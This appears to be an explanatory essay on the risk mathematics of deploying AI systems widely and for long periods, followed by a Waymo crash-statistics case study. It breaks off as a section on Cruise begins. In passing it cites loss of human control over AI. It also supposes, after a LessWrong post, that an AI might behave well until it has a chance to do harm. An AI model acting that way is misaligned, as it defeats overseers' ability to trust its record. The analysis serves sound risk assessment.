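# Choosing how widely and how long to deploy AI systems whose rare failures are costly

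## Exposure, hazard and cost: the basic model

Developers usually release an AI system as many copies of one model, which serve many people at once and keep running for months. If the system fails badly once in a million hours of use, almost no user will see a bad failure, but a million copies running together will produce about one an hour. Whoever deploys the system has to decide how widely and how long to run it, as well as whether to run it at all.

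The tools for that decision come from reliability engineering, insurance and economics, and they use four quantities that are easy to confuse. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, measured as the number of copies or users (breadth) times the length of use (duration). *Hazard* is the chance of a costly failure per unit of exposure, given that no failure has yet ended the deployment. The *cost of a failure* is the resulting loss, including repairs and permanent losses. The *value of risk reduction* is what it is worth to make a failure less likely by a given amount. Deployments with the same hazard can have very different chances of a failure if their exposure differs, and even when those chances are equal, a difference in the cost of a failure can justify opposite decisions.

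### A deployment in numbers

In an invented example, a company runs N copies of an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices, each for T hours. Each copy-hour brings a benefit b of $2 after running costs. A failure is a large payment to the wrong account. The hazard h is one in a million per copy-hour, and the cost C of a failure, in lost money and repair, is $500,000. After a failure, the company absorbs the loss and carries on.

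The expected number of failures is hNT. If we divide the exposure into many small slices, the chance of no failure in each slice is 1 minus h times its length. The product of these chances approaches exp(−hNT) as the slices shrink, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−hNT). Benefits total bNT and expected losses total hNTC, so the net value is NT(b − hC).

| | Formula | 10 copies, 2,000 hours | 1,000 copies, 2,000 hours |
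|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | NT | 20,000 copy-hours | 2 million copy-hours |
| Expected failures | hNT | 0.02 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 1 − exp(−hNT) | 2% | 86% |
| Net value | NT(b − hC) | $30,000 | $3 million |

When the hazard varies, the cumulative hazard H, which is the sum of the hazard over all the exposure, replaces hNT. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − exp(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this formula to the loss of human control over AI: a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. Conversely, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

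For small exposures, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are nearly equal. As exposure grows, the chance rises more slowly than the expected number because a probability cannot exceed one. If each action has hazard h, the chance of at least one harmful action in T actions between reviews is 1 − (1 − h)^T, so doubling T less than doubles that chance. At a hazard of 1% per action, the chance of harm is 9.6% for ten actions and 18.2% for twenty. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use this formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* but incorrectly write that doubling T more than doubles the probability. The expected number does grow in proportion to exposure, and where failures can repeat, it is the number to multiply by the cost of each failure. In one of their illustrations, human review leaves a 6.6 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible transfer per customer session,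 so a million sessions a year would produce about 660 such transfers.

A constant hazard is a simplification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that the steps of a task are independent. If a task has many necessary steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a clean run drops below one half at 69 steps. The paper then presents evidence that steps are not independent. When GPT-4, now an old model, edited code through SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may come from hard tasks, which cause both the earlier failure and the later one. Either way, errors cluster, so a single value of h averages over periods with few errors and periods with many.

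The hazard of one in a million also combines two stages: the invoice agent might prepare a wrongful payment once in 10,000 hours, and a limit on the payment server might stop 99 out of 100 of those payments. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates these stages, writing the expected loss per unit of exposure as the probability of a technical failure, times the probability that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, times the expected severity of that harm. Testing the model alone helps estimate only the first of these. Srivastava also warns that some harm arises without any failure, through misuse or through a system doing just what its owner intended, and a hazard estimated from failures will miss it. The scheme is a bookkeeping method, and Srivastava does not claim to have shown that it improves decisions.

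If hazard h and cost C rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the banks' formula for expected credit losses to AI agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how much the action can reach). They simulate 500,000 customer sessions of 12 actions each, with 3% of sessions under attack. An attack raises the hazard of a financial error from 0.004 to 0.18 per action, makes errors harder to reverse and multiplies their reach by 2.5. The product of the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 a session, while the simulated loss is $1,775. Attacked sessions make up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration, so there is no reason to expect the same factor of two elsewhere, but the direction of the error does generalize.

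### Nothing or everything

Exposure multiplies the whole bracket in NT(b − hC), so it cannot change whether deployment gains or loses money on average. In the invoice case, each copy-hour brings in $2 and costs 50 cents in expected losses. Every further copy-hour therefore adds $1.50, and the model gives no reason to stop at 1,000 copies or at 100,000. If a failure cost $3 million instead, each copy-hour would lose a dollar on average. The best number of copies would then be zero, and a cautious deployment of ten copies would still lose money, though less than a larger one. Deployment breaks even when the hazard equals b/C, which is four in a million at the original cost.

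Duration works the same way. If benefit, hazard and cost stay constant, a deployment worth running today is also worth running tomorrow. This conflicts with the common intuition that a system bound to fail eventually should be retired before it does. Over a year of continuous running, at least one of the company's thousand copies is practically certain to fail. They are still worth running because, on average, the benefit from the hours without failures outweighs the cost of the failures.

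Net value is a better measure of a deployment than a ratio such as benefit per dollar of expected cost, because a ratio can favor a system that does very little at very low cost. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at a cent per request, another completes 90% at ten cents, and each correct completion is worth a dollar. The first system has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, 20 against 9, but its net value per request is only 19 cents, against 80 cents for the second. A ratio also can't help in choosing scale, since in the basic model it is the same at every scale.

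Few real operators choose between nothing and everything, and they have good reasons. The plainest is that benefits diminish. Suppose the first copy of the invoice agent still brings $2 an hour, but each further copy brings slightly less, falling steadily to nothing at the 2,000th. The company should add copies until the last one brings only the 50 cents an hour it costs in expected losses, which happens at 1,500. If a failure cost $1 million, the company should stop at 1,000. When benefits diminish like this, changes in the hazard or the cost of a failure shift the best number of copies gradually rather than switching it between none and all.

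Losses can also grow faster than scale. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses the scope α of its AI deployment together with its spending s on security. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + s)]·λαθ − s

where θ is the capability of the AI, μ the firm's readiness to use it and λ the severity of a breach. Scope enters the expected loss twice, once because a wider deployment is easier to breach and again because a breach reaches further. With s fixed at 1, going from a scope of 1 to a scope of 2 multiplies the expected loss by 2.7. A firm that adjusts its security as it grows can bring the total of losses and security spending back into proportion with scope, at 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit whenever λθ is above one. The best scope is then θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), or zero if that is negative.

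With λ and μ both set to 4, the best scope is 2 at a capability of 1, falls to 1 at a capability of 4, and returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. Over a wide range, better AI therefore leads the firm to deploy less of it. Choi's result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems wider access and authority. Choi offers this as a description of firms whose controls lag behind, and does not claim that capability itself causes damage. Nagaraj and Lee add limits on human oversight as another source of disproportion, because reviewers can check only so much and the hazard per copy rises when the fleet outgrows them. Copies that share a flaw may also all fail at once (a common-cause failure), so the loss from a single event grows in proportion to the size of the fleet.

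Other assumptions fail for reasons related to time. A failure may be *terminal*, ending the deployment and all its later benefits. A deployment may be *irreversible*, meaning that the operator cannot fully withdraw it once the harm is known, so the damage from a wrong estimate of h continues. Operators may learn about failures through use, which is a reason to start small, or as time passes, which is a reason to wait. An operator or regulator may also impose a *risk cap*, a maximum accepted probability of failure that limits exposure whatever the benefits. Abbas and colleagues set such caps on every severe harm that has no defensible price, and allow them for harms that have one.

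The hazard can also change with age. Reliability engineers draw it as a "bathtub curve", high at first while faults come to light, then low and steady, then rising as parts wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the curve to AI. Software has no parts to wear out, so the article attributes the later rise to the widening gap between the data a system learned from and the world in which it works. Suppose the invoice agent's hazard is ten in a million for its first 100 hours and one in a million afterwards. Each copy then loses $300 on average in the first 100 hours and needs another 200 to earn it back, so a trial shorter than 300 hours loses money on average. When the hazard later rises, the company should stop once it reaches b/C. Some of the danger may depend not on age but on moving to a new and untried level of capability. Gan and others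 call this a step hazard, and distinguish it from the state hazard that builds up for as long as a system stays at one level.

### When the first failure is the last

Terminal failure changes the value of scale more than any of the other complications, and the mathematics is short. Suppose the first failure costs C and also shuts down all N copies permanently. The fleet as a whole fails at the rate hN, so it is still running after t hours with probability exp(−hNt). While it runs it earns Nb an hour and loses hNC an hour in expectation. Let r be the discount rate, the rate at which the company marks down money that arrives later. The value of the deployment is the sum of N(b − hC)·exp(−(r + hN)t) over all future time, which comes to

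N(b − hC) / (r + hN).

The fleet's hazard appears alongside the discount rate in the formula and has the same effect, since a benefit that may never arrive is worth less today, just as a delayed one is. C covers only losses other than the deployment's own future benefits. The formula already counts those as lost, so including them in C would count them twice.

As N grows, the value approaches b/h − C. The invoice agents work an average of a million copy-hours before the first failure, however many copies there are. Those hours produce $2 million of benefit and the failure costs $500,000, so the ceiling is $1.5 million. A larger fleet only gets through the hours sooner. On average, 1,000 copies last about six weeks and 10,000 copies about four days. At a discount rate of 5% a year, six copies already achieve half of the ceiling, 57 copies about 91% and 1,000 copies more than 99%. If failures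 were not terminal, 1,000 copies running indefinitely would be worth about $263 million.

The value never falls as N rises, so terminal failure alone does not make an intermediate fleet size best. It does make further copies almost worthless, so even a small cost per copy determines the best fleet size. If installing each copy costs $1,000, the best fleet has 87 copies. Without terminal failure, each copy would be worth about $263,000, and the installation cost would matter little.

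The chance of at least one failure was a poor guide when failures could repeat, but it matters now because the first failure is the only one. It still has to be weighed against what the deployment earns before that failure. A company that does not discount the future should be indifferent to the size of its fleet, since every size yields the same million hours of work before the failure.

### Lowering the hazard, the cost or the exposure

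Ehrlich and Becker (1972) gave economists the standard names for two ways of reducing a risk. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance lowers its size if it happens. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives examples of both. For cyber-attacks, access controls and staff training are self-protection, and backups are self-insurance. For floods, a barrier is self-protection, and raising electrical equipment is self-insurance. For the invoice agent, a second check on large transfers lowers h, and an agreement with the bank to recall payments within a day lowers C.

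The third lever is exposure, the amount of use. Economists of accident law make a similar distinction between a person's level of care and level of activity, since a careful driver still adds risk by driving more. They note that a negligence rule doesn't limit activity, because a driver who takes due care on every trip isn't liable, however many trips they take. A safety standard set per hour or per request for an AI system likewise doesn't limit total use. Srivastava's "exposure control" limits how far and how long a single failure can spread before someone contains it, so it mostly lowers the cost of each failure, C, rather than the amount of use.

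Unlike lowering the hazard or the cost of a failure, cutting exposure reduces the benefit in the same proportion as the expected loss. Halving NT halves both, so in the basic model a partial cut is never the best choice. It can be the best choice only if an assumption of the model fails, because the last copies bring little benefit, losses grow faster than in proportion to scale, or a cap binds.

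Reducing the hazard by a small amount d saves NTCd in expected losses. If a fix cuts the invoice agent's hazard by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8 in a million, it saves $200,000 for 1,000 copies running for 2,000 hours, but only $2,000 for ten copies. If the fix costs $50,000 to develop, it pays for itself at 250 copies or more. Wide deployments therefore justify more spending on safety, and the hazard at full scale may differ from the hazard measured in a small pilot, where the fix would not have been worth its cost.

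This can also make a wide deployment worthwhile where a narrow one is not. In the earlier case, where a failure costs $3 million and each copy-hour loses a dollar, a safeguard that halves the hazard turns that loss into a gain of 50 cents. If the safeguard has a fixed price of $400,000, the company needs 800,000 copy-hours to recover it, such as 400 copies running for 2,000 hours each. Below that scale, the company should not deploy, because it would lose money with or without the safeguard.

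Under terminal failure, lowering the hazard is also worth more because the benefits last longer. The same one-fifth cut raises the ceiling from $1.5 million to $2 million. A company that already has 1,000 copies would gain about $494,000 from that cut, but at most $9,000 from adding copies instead.

The expected loss is a product, hNTC, so using one lever reduces the value of the others. Once the bank agreement has halved C, the fix to h is worth half as much. How an operator should combine the levers depends on how it measures risk. Chong compares two measures that banks and insurers use. Value-at-Risk is the loss that an operator exceeds only with some small probability, say 5%, and it is zero when the chance of any loss is below that level. An operator who minimises it will use just enough self-protection to bring the chance of a loss below the threshold, rely on self-insurance alone,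 or do nothing. Tail Value-at-Risk averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases, so it includes rare, large failures, and the best plan may use both levers. The choice of measure matters a good deal for systems that seldom fail badly. For example, the ten-copy deployment above, with its 2% chance of a failure, has a 95% Value-at-Risk of zero, whatever a failure costs.

Spending more on self-insurance cannot recall a stolen dataset or an irrevocable payment. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action in time, no amount of detection or recovery brings the loss within an acceptable bound. The operator can instead reduce exposure or make the action impossible, for instance by withholding the permission it requires.

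### A known hazard and an uncertain one

So far we have treated h as a known number. In practice an operator often has only a guess, and the model gives different results for a guess than for a known rate of the same size.

A system with a known hazard of 0.01 per unit of exposure has a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 units. Suppose a second system has a 10% chance of being badly flawed, with a hazard of 0.1 per unit, and is otherwise perfectly safe, so its average hazard is also 0.01. It will almost surely fail within 100 units if it is flawed and will never fail otherwise, so its chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

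*The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws this distinction for catastrophic risk from AI. It withdraws the general form of an earlier argument that an AI system with a 5% chance of destroying the world in one month would have about a 95% chance of doing so over five years, since 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05. The risk does compound this way if the 5% is a known rate of chance failure that applies anew each month (aleatory uncertainty). But if the 5% reflects doubt about whether the system is safe at all (epistemic uncertainty), and a dangerous system would act at once, the risk is 5% after a month and still 5% after five years.

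In the discussion below the post, one commenter imagined a system that fails on 1% of all possible questions, without anybody knowing which. The system is deterministic, but each new question is close to an independent draw, so the risk still compounds. Risk compounds when each unit of exposure brings a new chance of failure rather than repeating an old one. A commenter who keeps computer services running for a living reported that most of the risk comes right after switching something on. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse for all the quantities that researchers use it to describe.

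The uncertain system is less likely to fail, but whether it is the better choice depends on how failures affect the operator. Suppose failures can repeat and each causes the same loss. Both systems have an expected one failure over the 100 units, so an operator who cares only about the average loss should be indifferent between them. But the system with the known hazard has a 0.4% chance of five or more failures, while the uncertain one has a chance of nearly 10%, so an operator whom five failures would ruin should prefer the known hazard. If the first failure is terminal, the operator should prefer the uncertain system, because it has a 90% chance of running indefinitely without failure.

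When the rate is uncertain, the operator can also learn about it from the system's record. If the uncertain system gets through 20 units without a failure, the probability that it is flawed drops from 10% to about 1.5%, and its average hazard from 0.01 to about 0.0015. The same record would not change the estimate for a system whose hazard is known. The assumption that nothing changes over time therefore fails for the uncertain system even when the system itself stays the same, because the operator's estimate changes. The LessWrong post adds that an AI system in particular might behave well until it has the opportunity to do harm, in which case a period without failures would be weak evidence of safety.

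There may be no record of the most serious failures to learn from. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical support and are mostly experts' best guesses, and recommends that analysts use other tools for uncertainty alongside probabilities. Rare but observable failures are easier to assess, but this can take a lot of exposure. In the example above, the flawed version failed once in ten units, so 20 clean units were informative. Ruling out a flaw that causes one failure per million copy-hours to the same degree takes two million clean copy-hours, which is 2,000 hours of running all thousand of the company's agents.

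## Waymo's driverless taxis: how many miles show that a system is safe enough

For common failures, dividing the number of failures by the miles driven gives an estimate of the hazard. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. This method fails when the failure has not happened yet. It would give a car that has driven a million miles without killing anybody a death rate of zero, and no car is that safe. A record with no failures can still put an upper limit on the hazard, and a longer record gives a lower limit.

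### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials fails with a small probability p, the chance of no failures is about exp(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If p were above 3/n, there would therefore be a less than 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p, and call this shortcut the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of 3%, and a million miles without a failure give a bound of three failures per million miles.

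The 95% means that a system whose hazard is above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is equivalent to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years (Strigini, 2021). Showing that a fleet is only slightly safer takes far more driving, because a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from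 Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles for a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one. Such a fleet would kill about 43 people over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

The 275-million-mile test is also easy to fail. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of passing by having none. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is worse than human drivers.

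Other industries faced this problem earlier. Civil aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, so the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without one before certification. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of careful development instead of statistical proof about design faults, including those in software. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both careful development and independent checks that include statistical testing, though the systems it covers usually have less extreme targets.

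### What Waymo's record establishes about injuries

Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police reports for the same counties and cover surface streets only, and Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. It calculates 95% intervals with standard exact methods for counts of rare events. The crash counts in the table are reconstructed from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the interval for each reduction treats the human rate as known. Waymo shows that uncertainty about the human rate makes almost no difference once human drivers have covered more than 100 million miles.

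| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance does not explain reductions this large, so the remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo raises the human rate for injuries because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human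 drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles account for little of the gap.

The average combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo's taxis have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of the taxis' injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes hardly any driving in snow. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

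People still dispute the conclusion. In Bloomberg, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued that the question was open, partly because driverless cars make mistakes that humans would not, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the frequency of each kind of mistake is what matters. This reply is convincing for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, since the count already includes any injuries from strange mistakes. Zipper's point is stronger for deaths, because a rare and unfamiliar failure may not have happened yet.

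### Why the record does not settle the question of deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Fatal crashes belong to its category of serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it analyzed were fatal, unless Waymo could not obtain the police report for a fatal crash and marked it as unknown.

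At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. The next table shows what each possible count would imply, treating every fatal crash as one death.

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Total miles needed for a bound of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
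| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's record to June 2026 would have fallen just short of RAND's threshold even with no deaths. With three deaths, it would be consistent with a death rate more than twice that of human drivers. An operator who keeps extending the test after each death also gives an unsafe fleet several chances to pass, so the actual confidence is somewhat lower than the 95% in the last column.

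The national death rate is an imperfect standard for the taxis. It divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, whereas a fatal crash between a taxi and a private car counts in full against the taxi's miles alone. This makes the taxis look worse than equally safe human drivers. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. The national rate also mixes freeways and country roads with city streets.

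Waymo has indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Driverless taxis also eliminate the risks of a driver who is drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but the crash results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate. The reconstructions also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they provide little evidence about failures peculiar to the software.

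Philip Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, a post of June 17, 2024, estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that its cars were as safe as the average human driver. Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous vehicles, called the company's claim to be saving lives already "hype". Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, or 13 million miles a year at five miles a ride. He rounded the human rate to one fatal crash per 100 million miles and required three times that distance without one. Waymo would need 23 years to drive those 300 million miles, or 16.5 years at seven miles a ride.

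Waymo now drives "millions of miles per week". At two million miles a week, driving 300 million miles takes 2.9 years, and at four million it takes less than a year and a half. Counting all its driverless miles, the fleet needed only another 28.7 million after June 2026 to reach 300 million, or about 14 weeks at the lower pace. Growth has cut the wait from two decades to a little over two years, provided that nobody has died. Koopman's other objection, which does not depend on mileage, is that his calculation assumes no software update ever creates a new defect.

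Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions, because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare. It notes that recent driving makes up most of the total. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, an essay on the site Second Thoughts, quoted Waymo's dashboard at 96 million miles, and almost two-thirds of the total has been driven since then. Pooling makes sense for measuring what the service has done so far. To judge the next version, Waymo relies on a separate safety review before release. The old miles are still relevant to that judgment, to the extent that the new version resembles the old ones.

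### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines a test record with other knowledge by updating a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical equipment, such as nuclear protection systems, to avoid inventing those details.

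Zhao and colleagues start from a single belief, the assessor's probability θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor might be able to defend this belief with, for instance, simulations and checks on the car's safety monitors. In the main example, θ is 90% and ε is a hundredth of the human rate. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

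When nobody has died, this worst prior contains only two kinds of car. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal. Otherwise its death rate is just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Such a car is the hardest bad car to catch, because a worse one would be more likely to kill somebody during the test. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

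θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

With p set to the human rate, the formula requires 69 million clean miles if the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the goal, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10%. Starting at 50% requires 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. No amount of clean driving supports a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor started with no belief about rates that low.

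For an assessor who began at 90%, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the worst prior makes the good car nearly perfect, with one death in 10^15 miles, the floor that Zhao and colleagues set for unavoidable mechanical failures. A death in such a car would be so surprising that it counts as strong evidence that the car is the bad one. If the assessor could assume that no car does better than the engineering goal, the requirement would be about 500 million miles. That assumption would make no difference before a death.

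These calculations assume that each mile is an independent trial, but failures can cluster, and a shared fault can affect every taxi at once. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about independence and find that an assessor who begins with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long test without failures. In some cases, a record without failures supports less confidence than a record with a few, because a long run of successes may be a sign that successes are correlated.

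The records may also lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log lists both simply as failures, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Miles from older software and other cities

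The same method can take account of miles driven by an earlier version of the car. Zhao and colleagues add a second belief, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to establish its safety for an assessor who began 90% confident in it. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no clean miles of its own. If φ is 99%, it needs 19 million, and if φ is 80%, it needs 170 million. The same mathematics applies to a move from one city to another.

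The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, even though the new version is probably no worse. The assessor had direct confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but knows the new one only by comparison. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the old version even increase the requirement, because the closer to perfect the old version appears, the more seriously the assessor has to take the possibility that the new one is worse.

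Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a milder change, from winter to summer with the same car in the same city. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails at most once in 10,000 driving situations. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 in summer. Combined with 200 failure-free summer situations, the winter record raises confidence that the car fails at most once in 1,000 situations from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds very little. Other starting beliefs would give a different ratio, but in this model old evidence helps without ever fully replacing new evidence.

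In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it had begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The record from Phoenix and Los Angeles is probably a good guide to how Waymo will do in Las Vegas, but it's a poor guide to a Denver winter because none of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow.

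### Starting small and extending the trial

An operator deciding whether to run a fleet for another year needs to know the chance of an accident during that year. Bishop and colleagues estimate this chance, which is easier than determining whether a car meets a very low death rate. Their method, *confidence bootstrapping*, starts with a small fleet and uses each period without an accident to justify a further limited period of operation.

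In its simplest form, the method needs only a prior probability that the car has no dangerous design fault. Nobody knows how often such a fault would cause accidents, so the calculation uses the frequency that gives the highest future risk. That frequency is moderate, because a frequent fault would already have caused an accident and a very rare one is unlikely to cause one soon. Suppose the prior probability of no fault is 82%, and a faulty car would have had an even chance of getting this far without an accident. The clean record lowers the probability of a fault from 18% to about 10%. Over another period of the same length, the fault again has an even chance of causing an accident, so the risk is about 5%, and no other frequency makes it noticeably higher.

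The operator can therefore be 95% confident of running without an accident for another period as long as the one so far. Bishop and colleagues call this further period the confidence horizon. For a given prior, it is a fixed multiple of past operation, and a different prior gives a different multiple.

| Prior probability of no fault | Horizon, as a multiple of past vehicle-hours | Horizon, as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily from zero |
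|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet, as the last column shows. For a fleet of constant size and a prior of 92%, two months without an accident justify the next ten. In another example, five autonomous trucks run for two years at a restricted site. If the operator then adds ten trucks a month, the horizon falls from ten years to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. If a fleet grows exponentially, the horizon does not lengthen as accident-free time accumulates. With a multiple of five, the horizon ends when total exposure has grown sixfold, which takes about 2.6 doublings however long the fleet has already run.

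If the prior is right, the chance of an accident due to a design fault over the whole life of the fleet is at most the initial probability that such a fault exists. For a 92% prior that the car has no fault, that is 8%. Over long horizons this limit depends almost entirely on the prior, which comes from design checks and judgment. If the developer is overconfident, other road users bear the extra risk. An accident due to a design fault also ends the scheme, because it proves that the fault exists. The operator then has to repair the car and justify a new prior.

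No assessor could be very confident that cars on public roads are completely free of faults. Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for the early stages. An assessor who is 80% confident that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and who accepts a 10% risk in each stage, can run one car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the third. If the expansion stopped there, the assessor could justify running the nine cars for about 4.3 more months. The approximation holds for only about the first 100 vehicle-months. After that, it starts to matter that even a good car may have accidents.

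### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying their release leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, they found that early release prevents more harm.

The strength of this argument depends on whether early cars keep improving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles means about 35,000 deaths. If cars 10% safer than human drivers took over a tenth of those miles, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year, so waiting five years would mean about 1,700 more deaths. If the cars released after that wait were 90% safer, they would prevent about 3,100 deaths a year over the same share of miles. Waiting would save no additional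 lives if the early cars would also be 90% safer by then. But if early release meant that cars stayed only 10% safer, waiting would lead to fewer total deaths within eight months of the better cars' arrival. Experience on the road might speed up improvement, while a bad accident might set the technology back. Koopman worried about such a setback and warned that pressure from Alphabet to expand too fast could produce "a bad news story instead of a good one".

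Waymo's record gives some idea of how many more people would have been injured so far if it had waited to deploy its taxis. In a post on September 24, 2026, Waymo says that at least 841 people have avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person in each crash that its taxis prevented. The figure also depends on the assumption that each taxi mile replaced a human-driven mile, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Given the 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile, the taxis lower the number of injury crashes as long as each taxi mile replaces, on average, more than 0.18 of a human-driven mile.

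Gathering evidence on a limited scale risks little harm by comparison. Americans together drive 275 million miles in about 45 minutes. If driverless cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, a 275-million-mile test would cause about three additional deaths on average, and fewer if the operator stopped early. The same cars driving a tenth of the country's miles would cause about 3,500 additional deaths a year. The harm from delay is therefore a good argument for putting some cars on the road before anyone can prove they are safe, but a much weaker one for putting millions there.

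## Cruise's suspension: one fault in every vehicle

The calculations for Waymo mostly treated miles as independent, but the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them. In 2023 Cruise, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had to stop its whole driverless service after one collision exposed such a fault.

### Eleven weeks in San Francisco

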